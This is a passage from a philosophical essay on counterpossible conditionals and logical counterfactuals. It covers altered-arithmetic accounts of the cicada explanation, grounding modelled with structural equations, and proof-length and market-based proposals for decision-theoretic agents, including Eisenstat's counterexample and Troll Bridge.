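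Kocurek restates the worry with the supposition "A and not A". Anyone who supposes this should give probability 1 to A and also to not-A, although the probability of not-A has to be 1 minus that of A. He answers that the words "and" and "not" have two jobs here. A theorist uses them to state the laws of probability, and the agent uses them in her own thoughts, where they may work differently. Kocurek therefore writes ∧ and ¬ for the agent's words, and ∩ and − for the theorist's. On the supposition A ∧ ¬A,

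P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, but P*(A ∩ −A) = 0.

Under the first equation, the sentence the agent would express as "A and not A" is certain to hold in the imagined situation. Under the second, A cannot both hold and fail to hold there. There is a precedent in intuitionist logicians, who do not accept that every statement is either true or has a true negation. An intuitionist may therefore give "A or not A" a probability below 1. The theorist describing her beliefs can still divide all the cases into those where A holds and those where it does not, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

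For the sum, this means treating "the sum is 7336" and "the sum is 7337" as two sentences in the agent's language. In an imagined situation, both can be true, or only the second, even if the axioms are true there. The theorist's probabilities remain coherent because they range over situations, and each sentence is either true or not true in each situation. If every situation also has a definite payoff, the agent can calculate expected utilities. This repairs the specific fault that Schwarz found.

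Kocurek suggests that someone who supposes an impossibility is shifting the meanings of her words. To evaluate a counterpossible, she considers reasonable pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" clause true, and checks whether the "then" clause is true in them. Suppose she reinterprets "+" so that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. She can pair this interpretation with a world where the Paris calculator shows 7336, as it does now, or with one where it shows 7337. Both pairs make the supposition true, and nothing in the account favors either one. To prefer the second, she must already think that the display depends on the sum.

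Kocurek acknowledges that the range of interpretations is vast and that this is not a complete theory. He doubts that one graph or one ordering of worlds will suit every case, and he suggests that artificial agents could learn which ones bring them the most utility in typical situations. That might be enough for engineering. But a graph that brought high utility with familiar predictors could have the wrong arrows for a new predictor, and the agent would have no independent way to check them.

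Kocurek's answer also does not fully restore Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to Joyce's theorem. Schwarz's second objection to the appeal is that supposing functional decision theory recommends an act does not guarantee that the act takes place. If the theory recommended refusing to pay blackmailers, a blackmailer who was good at predicting would probably not make a threat, and there would be nothing to refuse. This conflicts with one of the theorem's conditions even if the probabilities are coherent.

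### What a small graph or a limited reasoner can escape

A graph might have only three variables, Sum, Paris and Tokyo, with the equations Sum = 7336, Paris = Sum and Tokyo = Sum. If we replace the first equation with Sum = 7337, the Paris and Tokyo displays both change to 7337. The graph satisfies equality and all of Galles and Pearl's rules. As with the digit in the long addition, no contradiction arises unless someone does the sum.

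Halpern helps explain why such a small model can include an impossible case. He proved that acyclic causal models correspond exactly to certain systems of closest worlds, which contain a world for every combination of values. A "world" here only has to give a value to each listed variable, so the row 7337, 7337, 7337 counts as one, even though no possible world in the ordinary sense matches it.

A short list of facts therefore escapes some of the difficulties, and a reasoner who has not finished her calculations escapes others:

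| Difficulty | Does a short list of facts avoid it? | Does it help if the reasoner has not done the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| The old value still follows | Yes, if she draws no conclusions beyond the graph's equations | Yes, until she finds the derivation |
| There are infinitely many facts | Yes | Yes, if she considers only finitely many |
| Equivalent facts imply each other | Only if she leaves one out or chooses a direction | No, since she can know that they are equivalent without knowing whether they are true |
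| The sum has only one value | No, since listing a second value does not reveal its effects | Yes, while she is still uncertain |
| One number has two names | Yes, if she leaves one name out | Yes, until she proves that they name the same number |

Two kinds of graph fail no matter how short the list is or how little the reasoner has worked out. The first keeps the axioms and treats everything that follows from them as downstream. Cutting the arrows into the sum doesn't remove the contradiction in this graph, even if nobody has found it. The second uses entailment to set the direction of its arrows, but any two theorems entail each other, so entailment can't determine which way an arrow should point.

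Relying on unfinished calculations also creates a problem for functional decision theory, because Fiona can foresee her own choice. She could keep using the arrows she drew before she foresaw it, but she would then need a reason to trust them over the ones she would draw now.

The three-variable graph also lacks a general rule for placing its arrows. We drew them from the sum to the displays, which is easy to defend because a calculator's circuits are physically linked to its screen. But if we add 7336 − 1048 as a fourth variable, no circuit connects it to the sum. An arrow between them would need some other basis, such as the length of the proofs or the pattern of a limited reasoner's uncertainty.

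## What scientific explanation can teach about altering mathematics

Philosophers of science have their own reason to ask what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Some physical facts seem to hold partly because of mathematics. According to a popular theory of explanation, one fact explains another only if the second would have been different without the first. Applying this theory to mathematics means supposing that a mathematical fact were different and working out how the physical world would differ.

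### Why some cicadas wait 13 years

Some North American periodical cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years, and others have one of 17 years. The philosopher Alan Baker offered them as an example of a physical fact with a mathematical explanation. Suppose that ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and that the cicadas' predators also appear periodically. Cicadas then do best if they seldom emerge in the same year as a predator. If the two emerge together once, they next do so after the lowest common multiple of their cycles, in years:

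| Cicada's cycle | 2-year predator | 3-year predator | 4-year predator | 6-year predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 78 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 18 |

A 12-year cicada meets all four predators every time it emerges, while a 13-year cicada meets each one only at every second, third, fourth or sixth emergence, depending on the predator. In this range, every cicada except the 13-year and 17-year ones meets at least one of these predators at every emergence. Those two avoid this because 13 and 17 are prime.

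In another example, bees build hexagonal cells because hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter, and so use the least wax. Similarly, nobody could walk through eighteenth-century Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, because such a walk requires that at most two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and all four did.

In *Mathematical Explanation In Science* (2009), Baker answers objections to his claim that the mathematics is indispensable to such explanations. Knowles and Saatsi (2021) argue in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* that mathematics helps make an explanation general only by making information about physical dependencies easier for us to grasp. On that view, one could describe the cicadas' advantage by listing which animals emerge in which years, and "13 is prime" would be a convenient summary of the list.

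### Altering a single product

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) assume that the mathematics does explain the cicadas' cycles. They ask how to evaluate conditionals such as "if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles".

They start from three steps that they find in every theory of counterfactuals. We choose some facts to hold fixed, alter the fact in the "if" clause, and let the change spread through the remaining facts. To ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock at a bottle, we might hold fixed everything up to just before the throw. Without the throw, the bottle stays whole. If we also held the future fixed, the alteration could not have any effect.

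In their view, altering a sum leads to a contradiction because we hold too much else fixed. They compare this to asking what would have happened if John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, while still holding fixed that his jacket was green. We would then conclude that green is blue. For arithmetic, they propose altering the sum, holding a portion of number theory fixed and checking for a contradiction. If there is one, we hold less fixed and try again, until we find the largest portion that doesn't produce a contradiction. If more than one portion qualifies, we choose the one that suits our purpose in asking.

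For 13 to have the factors 2 and 6, multiplication has to change. Baron and colleagues replace it with an operation that differs in a single case. If ⊗ stands for the new operation, then:

- 2 ⊗ 6 = 13, where ordinary multiplication gives 12.
- x ⊗ y = x × y for every other pair of numbers.

Every pair still has exactly one product, so the operation is consistent.

The altered arithmetic must then affect the cicadas. Baron and colleagues hold fixed a mapping between numbers and lengths of time in years, so the years must share the numbers' structure. If 13 has 2 and 6 as factors, a 13-year period must divide into two-year or six-year periods. Predators with those cycles would then meet a 13-year cicada every time it emerged, and evolution would not have favoured that length. Baron and colleagues also hold fixed as much as they can of the laws of nature and, typically, of the past up to some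 point.

They keep only the mapping to the cicadas' years and let all the others break. Numbers also describe gravity, and if that mapping were kept, an alteration that made squares behave like cubes would turn the inverse square law into an inverse cube law. Galaxies would then not form, and there would be no cicadas.

They test the procedure on three more alterations:

- If 17 had the extra factors 2 and 6, the 17-year cicadas would not have their cycle, for the same reason.
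- If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, the 13-year cicadas would keep their cycle. A 12-year cycle would merely be even worse than it is.
- If 13 had the extra factors 19 and 23, the 13-year cicadas would also keep their cycle, because ecological constraints rule out predators with cycles that long.

These are the results they wanted. They say openly that they assume which conditionals are true and look for a procedure that agrees.

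### Whether the change can be contained

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that we cannot confine the alteration to 13. She derives a contradiction using only a few small numbers:

- 2 ⊗ 3 = 6, so 2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 2 ⊗ 6 = 13.
- 2 ⊗ 2 = 4, so (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 4 ⊗ 3 = 12.

She writes both products without brackets, as 2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3, and concludes that 12 would equal 13. With brackets, the two lines conflict only if ⊗ is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't change the result. Baron and colleagues can therefore avoid the contradiction by giving up associativity.

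This change still disrupts more of arithmetic than they suggest. They say that the new operation preserves the theorems of the old one except where changing 13's factors requires otherwise, but it also changes 12. In ordinary arithmetic, 6 is the only number that gives 12 when doubled. Under the new operation no number does, so 12 is no longer even. Kasirzadeh also points out that the change undermines the theorem that every number has its own prime factorisation, since the primes 2, 2 and 3 now lead to both 12 and 13. She asks why an arithmetic so different from the ordinary one should be relevant to explaining real cicadas.

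Baron and colleagues expected further contradictions to appear and replied that we need to remove only those that bear on the question. When we imagine Suzy not throwing the rock, we don't work out what went on in her arm. The reply is reasonable when the remaining contradictions are far from the question, but one of them directly concerns the cicadas. A predator with a two-year cycle emerges two years after it last emerged, so it comes out in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and misses year 13. Addition has not changed, so this calculation still holds. To bring the predator out in year 13, we have to make its emergences follow the altered multiplication instead of the unaltered addition, and there is no biological reason to prefer that.

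Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, also sees a problem with the link between the two halves of the conditional. He also objects that the alteration changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Against this second objection, Baron and colleagues argue that if 17 were composite, it would still come between 16 and 18 and would still be the number of the Star in a tarot deck. They add that we can stipulate that we mean 17, just as we can stipulate that we mean a particular politician when we imagine that he never became prime minister.

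One could instead accept the contradictions and adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Baron and colleagues see no need for this in the cicada case. Kasirzadeh adds that such logics tolerate only some contradictions, and someone would have to show that 13 being composite is one of them.

She does give an example of successful reasoning with inconsistent mathematics. To find the slope of x², early users of calculus simplified ((x + ε)² − x²)/ε to 2x + ε, which requires a nonzero ε. They then treated ε as zero and got 2x. They avoided absurd conclusions because the information they used at any one time was consistent. An agent that recomputes only the equations in its graph similarly relies on limiting the information it uses.

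### Several ways to make 13 composite

The conditional about the factors 2 and 6 is fairly specific. If we ask only what would happen if 13 were not prime, we must first decide how it fails to be prime. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative in which 13 has only the factor 1. A prime has exactly two factors, so 13 would not be prime, but it would share even fewer factors with the predators' cycles, so the cicadas would keep their 13-year cycle.

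One could also keep the rule that each multiple of 2 is 2 more than the one before. If 2 × 6 is 13, then 2 × 7 is 15 and 2 × 8 is 17, so the two-year predators also emerge with the 17-year cicadas.

| Alteration | Is a 13-year cycle still a good one? | Is a 17-year cycle still a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 gives 13, and all other products stay the same | No | Yes |
| 2 × 6 gives 13, and later multiples of 2 still go up by 2 | No | No |
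| 13 has only the factor 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 19 × 23 gives 13, and all other products stay the same | Yes, unless there are 19-year or 23-year predators | Yes |

Even the last row depends on a choice about the ecology. Baron and colleagues get their answer by holding the actual ecological limits fixed. But Kasirzadeh argues that if a 13-year life could contain 23-year periods, cicadas that live for 13 years could also live for 23. The ecological limits would then differ, and there might be predators with such cycles.

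Kasirzadeh accepts that some conditionals about impossibilities are true and others false. For example, she agrees that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. She objects that Baron and colleagues seem to have chosen an alteration that gives the answer they wanted, and could have chosen another to get the opposite answer. Their appeal to the purpose of the question doesn't remove this worry, because two people with the same purpose could choose different rows of the table.

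In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), Baron, Colyvan and Ripley extend their approach to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. According to Kasirzadeh, one of the two instructions they add is to preserve as many intrinsic properties as possible of whatever we alter. She objects that they never explain what makes a property of a number intrinsic. If we count changes to 13's factors, her rival alteration also does better, since losing one factor is a smaller change than gaining two.

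The other instruction is to hold fixed the general principles upstream of the altered fact and let the facts downstream vary. Their example is that the product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6, partly because at least one of the three is even. If none of 503, 504 and 505 were even, and we kept the principle that a product is even only when one of its factors is, their product would be odd and therefore not divisible by 6.

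Kasirzadeh raises two objections. First, 504 is 252 × 2, so if 504 is not even, neither is 2, and 2 is then not divisible by itself. Second, the consequence follows so immediately that a change has no room to spread. The first objection assumes that we keep 504 = 252 × 2, whereas an intervention would cut the arrow from that equation to 504's evenness. But 504 is also 126 × 4 and 63 × 8, and cutting one arrow leaves the others in place, as it does when there are many ways to work out a sum. We can separate upstream facts from downstream ones only if we know all the arrows, just as functional decision theory assumes that we already have a graph.

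Work since 2024 provides ways to represent altered mathematics. In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) observes that mathematical facts hold in every causal model, so an agent already knows them all. On the usual definition of explanation, they therefore cannot help explain anything to her. He solves this by letting the agent consider "impossible" possible worlds, in which mathematical facts can be false.

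The philosopher Daniel Nolan had earlier proposed that any possible world is more like ours than any impossible one. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) adds structure among the impossible worlds by separating those where logic behaves normally from "anti-logical" ones. This could place a world with an altered multiplication table closer to ours than one with an outright contradiction. But a world where 13 has too many factors and one where it has too few could both have normal logic, so ranking them would require another criterion.

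### Explaining the cicadas without altering arithmetic

Kasirzadeh thinks we can explain the cicadas' life cycles by imagining a different ecology rather than different mathematics. If conditions limited life cycles to between 14 and 16 years, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. For the mathematics, she follows the philosopher Marc Lange, who treats mathematical facts as constraints stronger than the laws of nature. Given the ecology and evolutionary pressure, the cycle had to be a prime number of years, and we can understand this without asking what would happen if 13 were not prime.

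Her proposal resembles Schwarz's suggestion that agents should suppose they are a different kind of agent. Both replace an impossible supposition with a possible one and leave open what depends on the mathematical fact itself.

In *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics* (2021), Lange grants that conditionals with mathematically impossible "if" clauses can be substantively true or false, but argues that counterfactual accounts make it too easy for a proof to count as explanatory and do not capture the asymmetry of explanation. In *Counterfactual scheming* (2020), Baron accepts a related criticism, that the counterfactual approach does not distinguish explanatory from non-explanatory uses of mathematics in science. He therefore requires an explanatory conditional to be an instance of a general scheme, an idea he takes from the theory that explanations unify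 different phenomena.

An agent choosing an act needs true conditionals, whether or not they explain anything, so the charge of being too easy matters less to her. The asymmetry is very important to her because it corresponds to the direction of an arrow.

Mark Povich uses Baron and colleagues' procedure to recover the right direction of explanation in one kind of case. In *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, he considers Terry, who fails to untie a shoelace because it contains a trefoil knot. No one can turn a trefoil into an unknotted loop without cutting the lace. If trefoils and unknotted loops were equivalent, Terry would arguably have untied that shoelace. But it is arguably false that, on the same supposition, a shoelace he did untie would have contained a trefoil. This gives the result Povich wants, that the mathematics explains why Terry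 failed with the knotted lace, but not why the lace he untied had no trefoil in it. In both conditionals, the alteration is to mathematics and the effect is on a shoelace, so they do not show how to choose a direction between two theorems.

In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), James Woodward, who developed a leading theory of causal explanation in terms of interventions, explores another way to loosen the requirements. An explanation would still have to answer questions about what would have been different, but the answers would not have to describe interventions. This would suit mathematics well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intervention as a causal process of a suitable kind that comes from outside the system, and no such process acts on the number 13.

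Woodward had earlier discussed the claim that planetary orbits are stable in four-dimensional space-time but would be unstable in five dimensions. He found it implausible to read this as a prediction about intervening on the number of dimensions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that a formal theory of counterfactuals does not need interventions.

When an agent considers a different decision, Pearl's intervention operator prevents her from inferring that her reasons would also have been different. A theory of dependence without interventions would have to block this inference in some other way.

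### Structural equations without causes

Baron and colleagues also draw the cicada explanation as a graph. Each node is a statement with the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A node with parents takes the lowest of their values, so it is true only if they all are. One node states that 13 and 17 are coprime with 2 and 3, meaning that they share no factor with them except 1. Its parents state that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime and that a prime is coprime with every other number. (The last statement is too strong, since 13 and 26 share the factor 13, but it is correct for numbers smaller than the prime.)

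Baron and colleagues set the coprimality node to 0 by ignoring its equation, leaving both numbers prime, and recomputing the nodes downstream. The cicadas then do not evolve 13-year and 17-year cycles. Removing the two-year predator from the graph has the same effect on the final node. They emphasise how similar the two interventions are, although one alters mathematics and the other an animal population.

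The similarity depends on equations that they wrote themselves. If we set "13 is prime" to 0, the graph sets the coprimality node to 0 as well. But in Kasirzadeh's rival alteration, 13 has only the factor 1, so it is not prime but is still coprime with 2 and 3. Even in ordinary arithmetic, 25 is coprime with 2 and 3 without being prime. The equation fits the alteration they had in mind, but the graph does not show that they had to choose among alterations.

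Another of their graphs is closer to the case of two calculators that depend on one sum. Cicadas that avoid predators and bees that save wax both face the problem of getting the best result under a constraint. Baron and colleagues suggest altering the general mathematics of such problems, which would change the optimal strategy for both insects at once. Both species would depend on the same mathematical node, though neither influences the other.

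Metaphysicians have made a broader proposal of this kind for grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it hold. A standard example is that the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does. Schaffer's *Grounding in the Image of Causation* (2016) bases a formalism for grounding on structural equation models, in which this example has the equation Set = Socrates. Setting Socrates to 0 removes the set, but setting the set to 0 leaves Socrates in place. The equation therefore gives the dependence a direction, even though neither can exist without the other.

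Alastair Wilson went further in 2018 and identified grounding with a metaphysical kind of causation, which he explained in terms of counterfactuals and interventions. *Classifying Dependencies* proposes to distinguish grounding from ordinary causation by the kind of principle behind the dependence. For instance, a law of nature connects the striking of a match to its flame, whereas a principle of set theory connects Socrates to the set whose only member is Socrates. Kocurek lists the accounts of Schaffer, Wilson, and Baron and colleagues among those that functional decision theorists could use for counterpossibles.

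Other philosophers dispute the analogy. In *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, Kathrin Koslicki argues that structural equation models are harder to apply to grounding than Schaffer supposes. Sara Bernstein rejects the analogy in *Grounding is not Causation*. In *Running Causation Aground*, Andersen (2023) argues that stretching causal models to cover grounding distorts the features that make those models attractive.

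Andersen's criticism seems the most serious for anyone who hopes to use such models for logical facts. Causal models are valuable partly because experiments can show that their arrows are wrong. No experiment could show that the arrow from Socrates to his set is wrong. We draw it because we already believe that the set depends on him, and most people have no comparable belief about an addition and the matching subtraction.

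### Altering a decision function

Suppose Fiona uses Baron and colleagues' procedure in Newcomb's problem. Her function returns "take only box B", and she wants to know what would happen if it returned "take both boxes". She can replace it with a function that returns "take both boxes" on her present input and agrees with the old one on every other input. Like ⊗, the new function is consistent. The procedure also requires a mapping to carry the change into the world.

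She then has to decide which mappings to hold fixed. If she keeps only the mapping from the function to her own act, she should take both boxes. If she also keeps the mapping from the function to the predictor's model of her, she should take only box B. Baron and colleagues could keep the mapping to the cicadas' years and drop the mapping to gravity because they knew which conditionals they wanted to be true. Fiona can't choose this way, because she is trying to find out which of these conditionals are true.

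The advice to hold the past fixed up to some point raises the same difficulty. If that point is the moment of her choice, the prediction is already fixed. To let the prediction vary, she must choose a point before the predictor modelled her, just as the cicada example requires a point before the cicadas evolved.

She must also decide which facts about the predictor's computer to give up. The computer reaches its forecast through many small steps, much as the two-year predator reaches each emergence by waiting another two years. If every step works as before, the forecast cannot change, so Fiona has to let at least one step fail while holding fixed that the computer's result matches her function. Baron and colleagues leave such decisions to the context of the question, but the designer of an artificial agent would have to make them in advance, for predictors the agent has not yet met.

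## Finding dependencies from proofs and the order of derivation

In physics, the order of events in time rules out many arrows without an experiment. For instance, a storm at noon cannot be upstream of the air pressure at ten o'clock. Mathematical facts have no dates, but a reasoner has to derive them in some order, and some take far longer to derive than others. In the long addition, someone who works from right to left finds each carry before the digit it affects. If a logical fact can depend only on facts earlier in such an order, the carry is upstream of the digit, and the arrows cannot form a loop.

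### Short proofs and long refutations

Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to use proofs for this purpose in May 2015, at a decision theory workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He conjectured that ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of a supposition φ if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not-ψ".

If φ is refutable, both proofs exist, because a refutation of φ shows that φ implies every statement. The condition can therefore hold only if φ takes a long time to refute. Roughly, a consequence counts under Garrabrant's conjecture if a reasoner would reach it well before discovering that φ is false.

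Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo multiply the same pair of thousand-digit numbers, and the thousandth digit of the product, counting from the right, is a 4. Now suppose that digit had been a 7. The proof that the Paris calculator's program would then output a 7 in that place is short, because a single general proof shows that the program multiplies correctly. Proving that it would output something else apparently requires working out the actual digit, which takes about half a million single-digit multiplications by the school method. The conjecture therefore gives the natural answer, that the Paris calculator would output a 7. It doesn't support the claim that the calculator would catch fire, because the only way to prove that is to refute the supposition first.

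But this doesn't tell us the direction of the dependence. It is just as easy to prove that if the program output a 7, the product would have a 7 there, so the conjecture supports that conditional too, even though an intervention on the program's output should not change the product. The conjecture is also of little use for 6288 + 1048 = 7337, which anyone can refute in a few lines.

People at the workshop called the conjecture the "Trolljecture" because it looked obviously wrong, but they kept failing to find a good counterexample. Garrabrant deliberately left it informal. He did not define a genuine counterfactual consequence or say which proof system to use when measuring length, and he suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" for now.

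### An agent that searches for proofs

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The counterexample consists of an agent, A, and a universe, U, that pays the agent. PA stands for Peano arithmetic.

```
U():
    if A() ≠ 1: return 5
    if PA is inconsistent: return 0
    return 10

A():
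    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

The agent can always get 5 by returning 2, so it returns 1 only if it can prove that doing so pays 10. Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so it seems clear that returning 1 would pay 10. However, PA proves that it would pay 0. A slightly shortened version of Eisenstat's argument starts from the supposition that A() = 1:

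1. A returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
2. A successful search is something PA can verify by checking the proof that the search found. So PA also proves "A() = 1".
3. From these two statements, PA proves "U() = 10".
4. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
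6. When A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, U returns 0.

Every step, including Gödel's theorem, can be carried out inside PA. PA therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite, "A() = 1 implies U() ≠ 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the statement A is looking for, so A would return 1 and U would return 0. A proof that this combination never happens would therefore amount to a proof that PA is consistent, which PA cannot give. Since PA proves only one of the two implications, Garrabrant's condition is satisfied however one defines "much shorter". According to the conjecture, if A had returned 1, U would have returned 0 and, by the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent.

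The search fails, because if it succeeded, A would return 1 and, by the argument above, PA would be inconsistent. So A returns 2 and gets 5.

The trouble also arises when the search is limited. Eisenstat also considers an agent that checks only proofs up to some length n. Although PA cannot refute A() = 1 in the unlimited example, it can here, with a proof that goes through the whole search and confirms that it fails. That refutation also proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", because a false statement implies anything. But every proof of this implication must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and returned 1. The misleading proof that U() = 0 only has to mention n, so its length grows roughly with the number of digits in n. If n rises from a million to a trillion, the shortest refutation grows from over a million symbols to over a trillion, while n grows from 7 digits to 13.

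Eisenstat trusts the intuition over the proof because the proof's first step reasons from the agent's act back to the success of its search. The search causes the act, so this is like pushing the barometer's needle down and concluding that the air pressure is low. The step is logically valid, but surgery on a causal graph would block it. If we set A's output to 1 and leave the search as it was, PA remains consistent and U returns 10.

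This diagnosis is convincing, but it relies on knowing that the search is upstream of the output. We know this from the order in which the program runs rather than from proof lengths, and the conjecture was meant to work without such knowledge.

A defender could say that the verdict is right for a reasoner who relies only on PA and so can't be sure that PA is consistent. Eisenstat answers that this uncertainty might justify giving some probability to 0 and some to 10, whereas the conjecture gives a definite 0.

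A broader search for proofs does not prevent the failure either. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that looks for proofs about every pairing of an action with a utility and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. It gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing is disastrous. The agent would then cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing has a good outcome. In that case, PA would prove that the agent crosses and that crossing is both good and disastrous, so PA would be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that crossing is disastrous, then crossing is disastrous". By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", it also proves X. The agent therefore proves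 that crossing is disastrous and stays put.

### Comparing proofs from premises that conflict

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by starting from everything one wants to hold fixed, even if the premises contradict each other. Let d(ψ) be the length of the shortest proof of ψ from those premises. The weight of ψ is

d(not-ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(not-ψ)).

If ψ has a proof of 20 lines and not-ψ has one of 980 lines, ψ has a weight of 0.98. Inconsistent premises prove both statements, so the weight measures which one is proved sooner.

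To apply this to Eisenstat's example, we assume that A() = 1 and that PA is consistent. We can then derive U() = 10 almost immediately from U's code. A proof that U() = 0 would have to use Gödel's theorem, which takes much longer, so most of the weight goes to 10. This is the intuitive answer, but we got it by deciding in advance to hold the consistency of PA fixed.

The weights are also sensible when a contradiction is near. If the premises lead to a contradiction within a few lines, every statement has a fairly short proof, and no weight can get close to 0 or 1. Because the proof of Fermat's last theorem is so long, one can say a good deal about how mathematics would look if the theorem were false, but much less about how it would look if a simple sum were different. However, the length of the shortest proof does not reflect what a reasoner has overlooked. Mathematicians before 1901 reasoned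 quite coherently with a set theory that contained Russell's paradox, a contradiction only a few lines away that they had not noticed.

Eisenstat later found a counterexample to this version too, according to an update at the top of the post.

Garrabrant himself points out another weakness of proof length in *An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior*. Two proof systems can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths. For example, adding 6288 + 1048 = 7336 to PA as an axiom creates no new theorems, but it gives that sum a one-line proof and could change which of two proofs is shorter.

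He suggests replacing the shortest proof with a random process. We begin with a theory that contains only the supposition. We then repeatedly draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely, and add it if it is true and does not contradict the theory so far. The probability of ψ, given the supposition, is the chance that the finished theory implies ψ. These probabilities are coherent because every run ends with a consistent theory that implies each sentence or its negation.

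If we start from 6288 + 1048 = 7337, we might soon draw the two axioms that define addition and then have to reject the axiom that numbers with equal successors are equal. In another run, we might draw that axiom early and have to reject one of the addition axioms. The lottery therefore spreads probability across many altered arithmetics instead of choosing one. Garrabrant expects a simple proof of "φ implies ψ" to make ψ likely given φ without making φ likely given ψ, which would at least provide an asymmetry. He says he has not proved this and that his intuitions about the procedure could be very wrong.

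The lottery is independent of how one carries out proofs, but it depends on the language, because a sentence that is short in one notation may be long in another. It also may not avoid the counterexample. If we suppose that A() = 1 and draw the axioms behind Eisenstat's argument before the sentence "PA is consistent", we must reject that sentence when we draw it.

### Pricing consequences by how soon one can refute them

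Counterfactual induction applies the same idea to a market. It is a variant of logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and treats those probabilities as prices. Imaginary traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can keep making money without risking much. Over time, the prices come to reflect mathematical patterns that the algorithm has not yet proved.

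In an ordinary logical inductor, the conditional probability of ψ given φ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of φ. Once the algorithm has learned that φ is almost certainly false, both prices are tiny and a trader can distort their ratio very cheaply, which makes it an unreliable guide to what would follow if φ were true. People also don't seem to reason by dividing probabilities. When asked how a shortage of Estonian timber would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and think about what it would do to pencils.

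Counterfactual induction therefore gives each supposition its own market. Say the shortest proof of a contradiction from the supposition takes 1,000 symbols. If adding ψ shortens this to 100, then ψ fits badly with the supposition, and its value should be at most about 100/1,000 = 0.1. If the supposition is consistent but ψ contradicts it, the value of ψ is 0.

Taken as an exact value, this ratio fails for statements unrelated to the supposition. Neither such a statement nor its negation brings the contradiction any closer, so both would be worth 1, although exactly one of the two shares should pay out. The proposal therefore uses a version of the ratio only as an upper limit and adds further rules:

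- The values of a statement and its negation add up to 1.
- The supposition itself has the value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.
- Two statements have the same value if elementary logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") shows that they are equivalent given the supposition.

The resulting values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and for any smaller group of them, the statement that one of the group happens has a value of 0.5. This satisfies the rule for "or". There are four groups of three events, and each event belongs to three of those groups, so if any probability distribution sets the prices of the four statements, they add up to $3. Someone who sold one share in each would collect $3 and pay out $2, since each share pays its statement's value of $0.50. The proposal replaces probabilities with looser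 "valuations" to stop this. It leaves open whether values satisfying all the rules always exist.

How a statement is written also matters. A long, complicated statement can imply a short one and still be harder to refute, because someone who wants to use the short one must first prove the connection. Elementary logic can require "p and q" and "q and p" to have equal prices, but not 6288 + 1048 = 7337 and 2 × 3668 = 7337, because showing that these are equivalent takes arithmetic. The prices of these two equations can therefore differ just because they are written differently.

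Like the original conjecture, counterfactual induction does not determine the direction of dependence. If φ and ψ have short proofs from each other and are both hard to refute, then each has a high value on the supposition of the other. The market measures how closely two statements are connected, but an agent who wants to intervene also needs to know which one would stay the same if she altered the other.

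### Logical time

Abram Demski's *Logical Time* centers on the order of derivation. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. Her actual move depends on the imagined game, even though that game was never played. Demski says that she is logically later than the imagined game, and that anyone who predicts something is trying to be logically later than it.

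Two agents who try to predict each other are then competing to be logically later, which is not always wise. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who goes straight without considering what the other will do is logically earlier, and an opponent who predicts this has to swerve.

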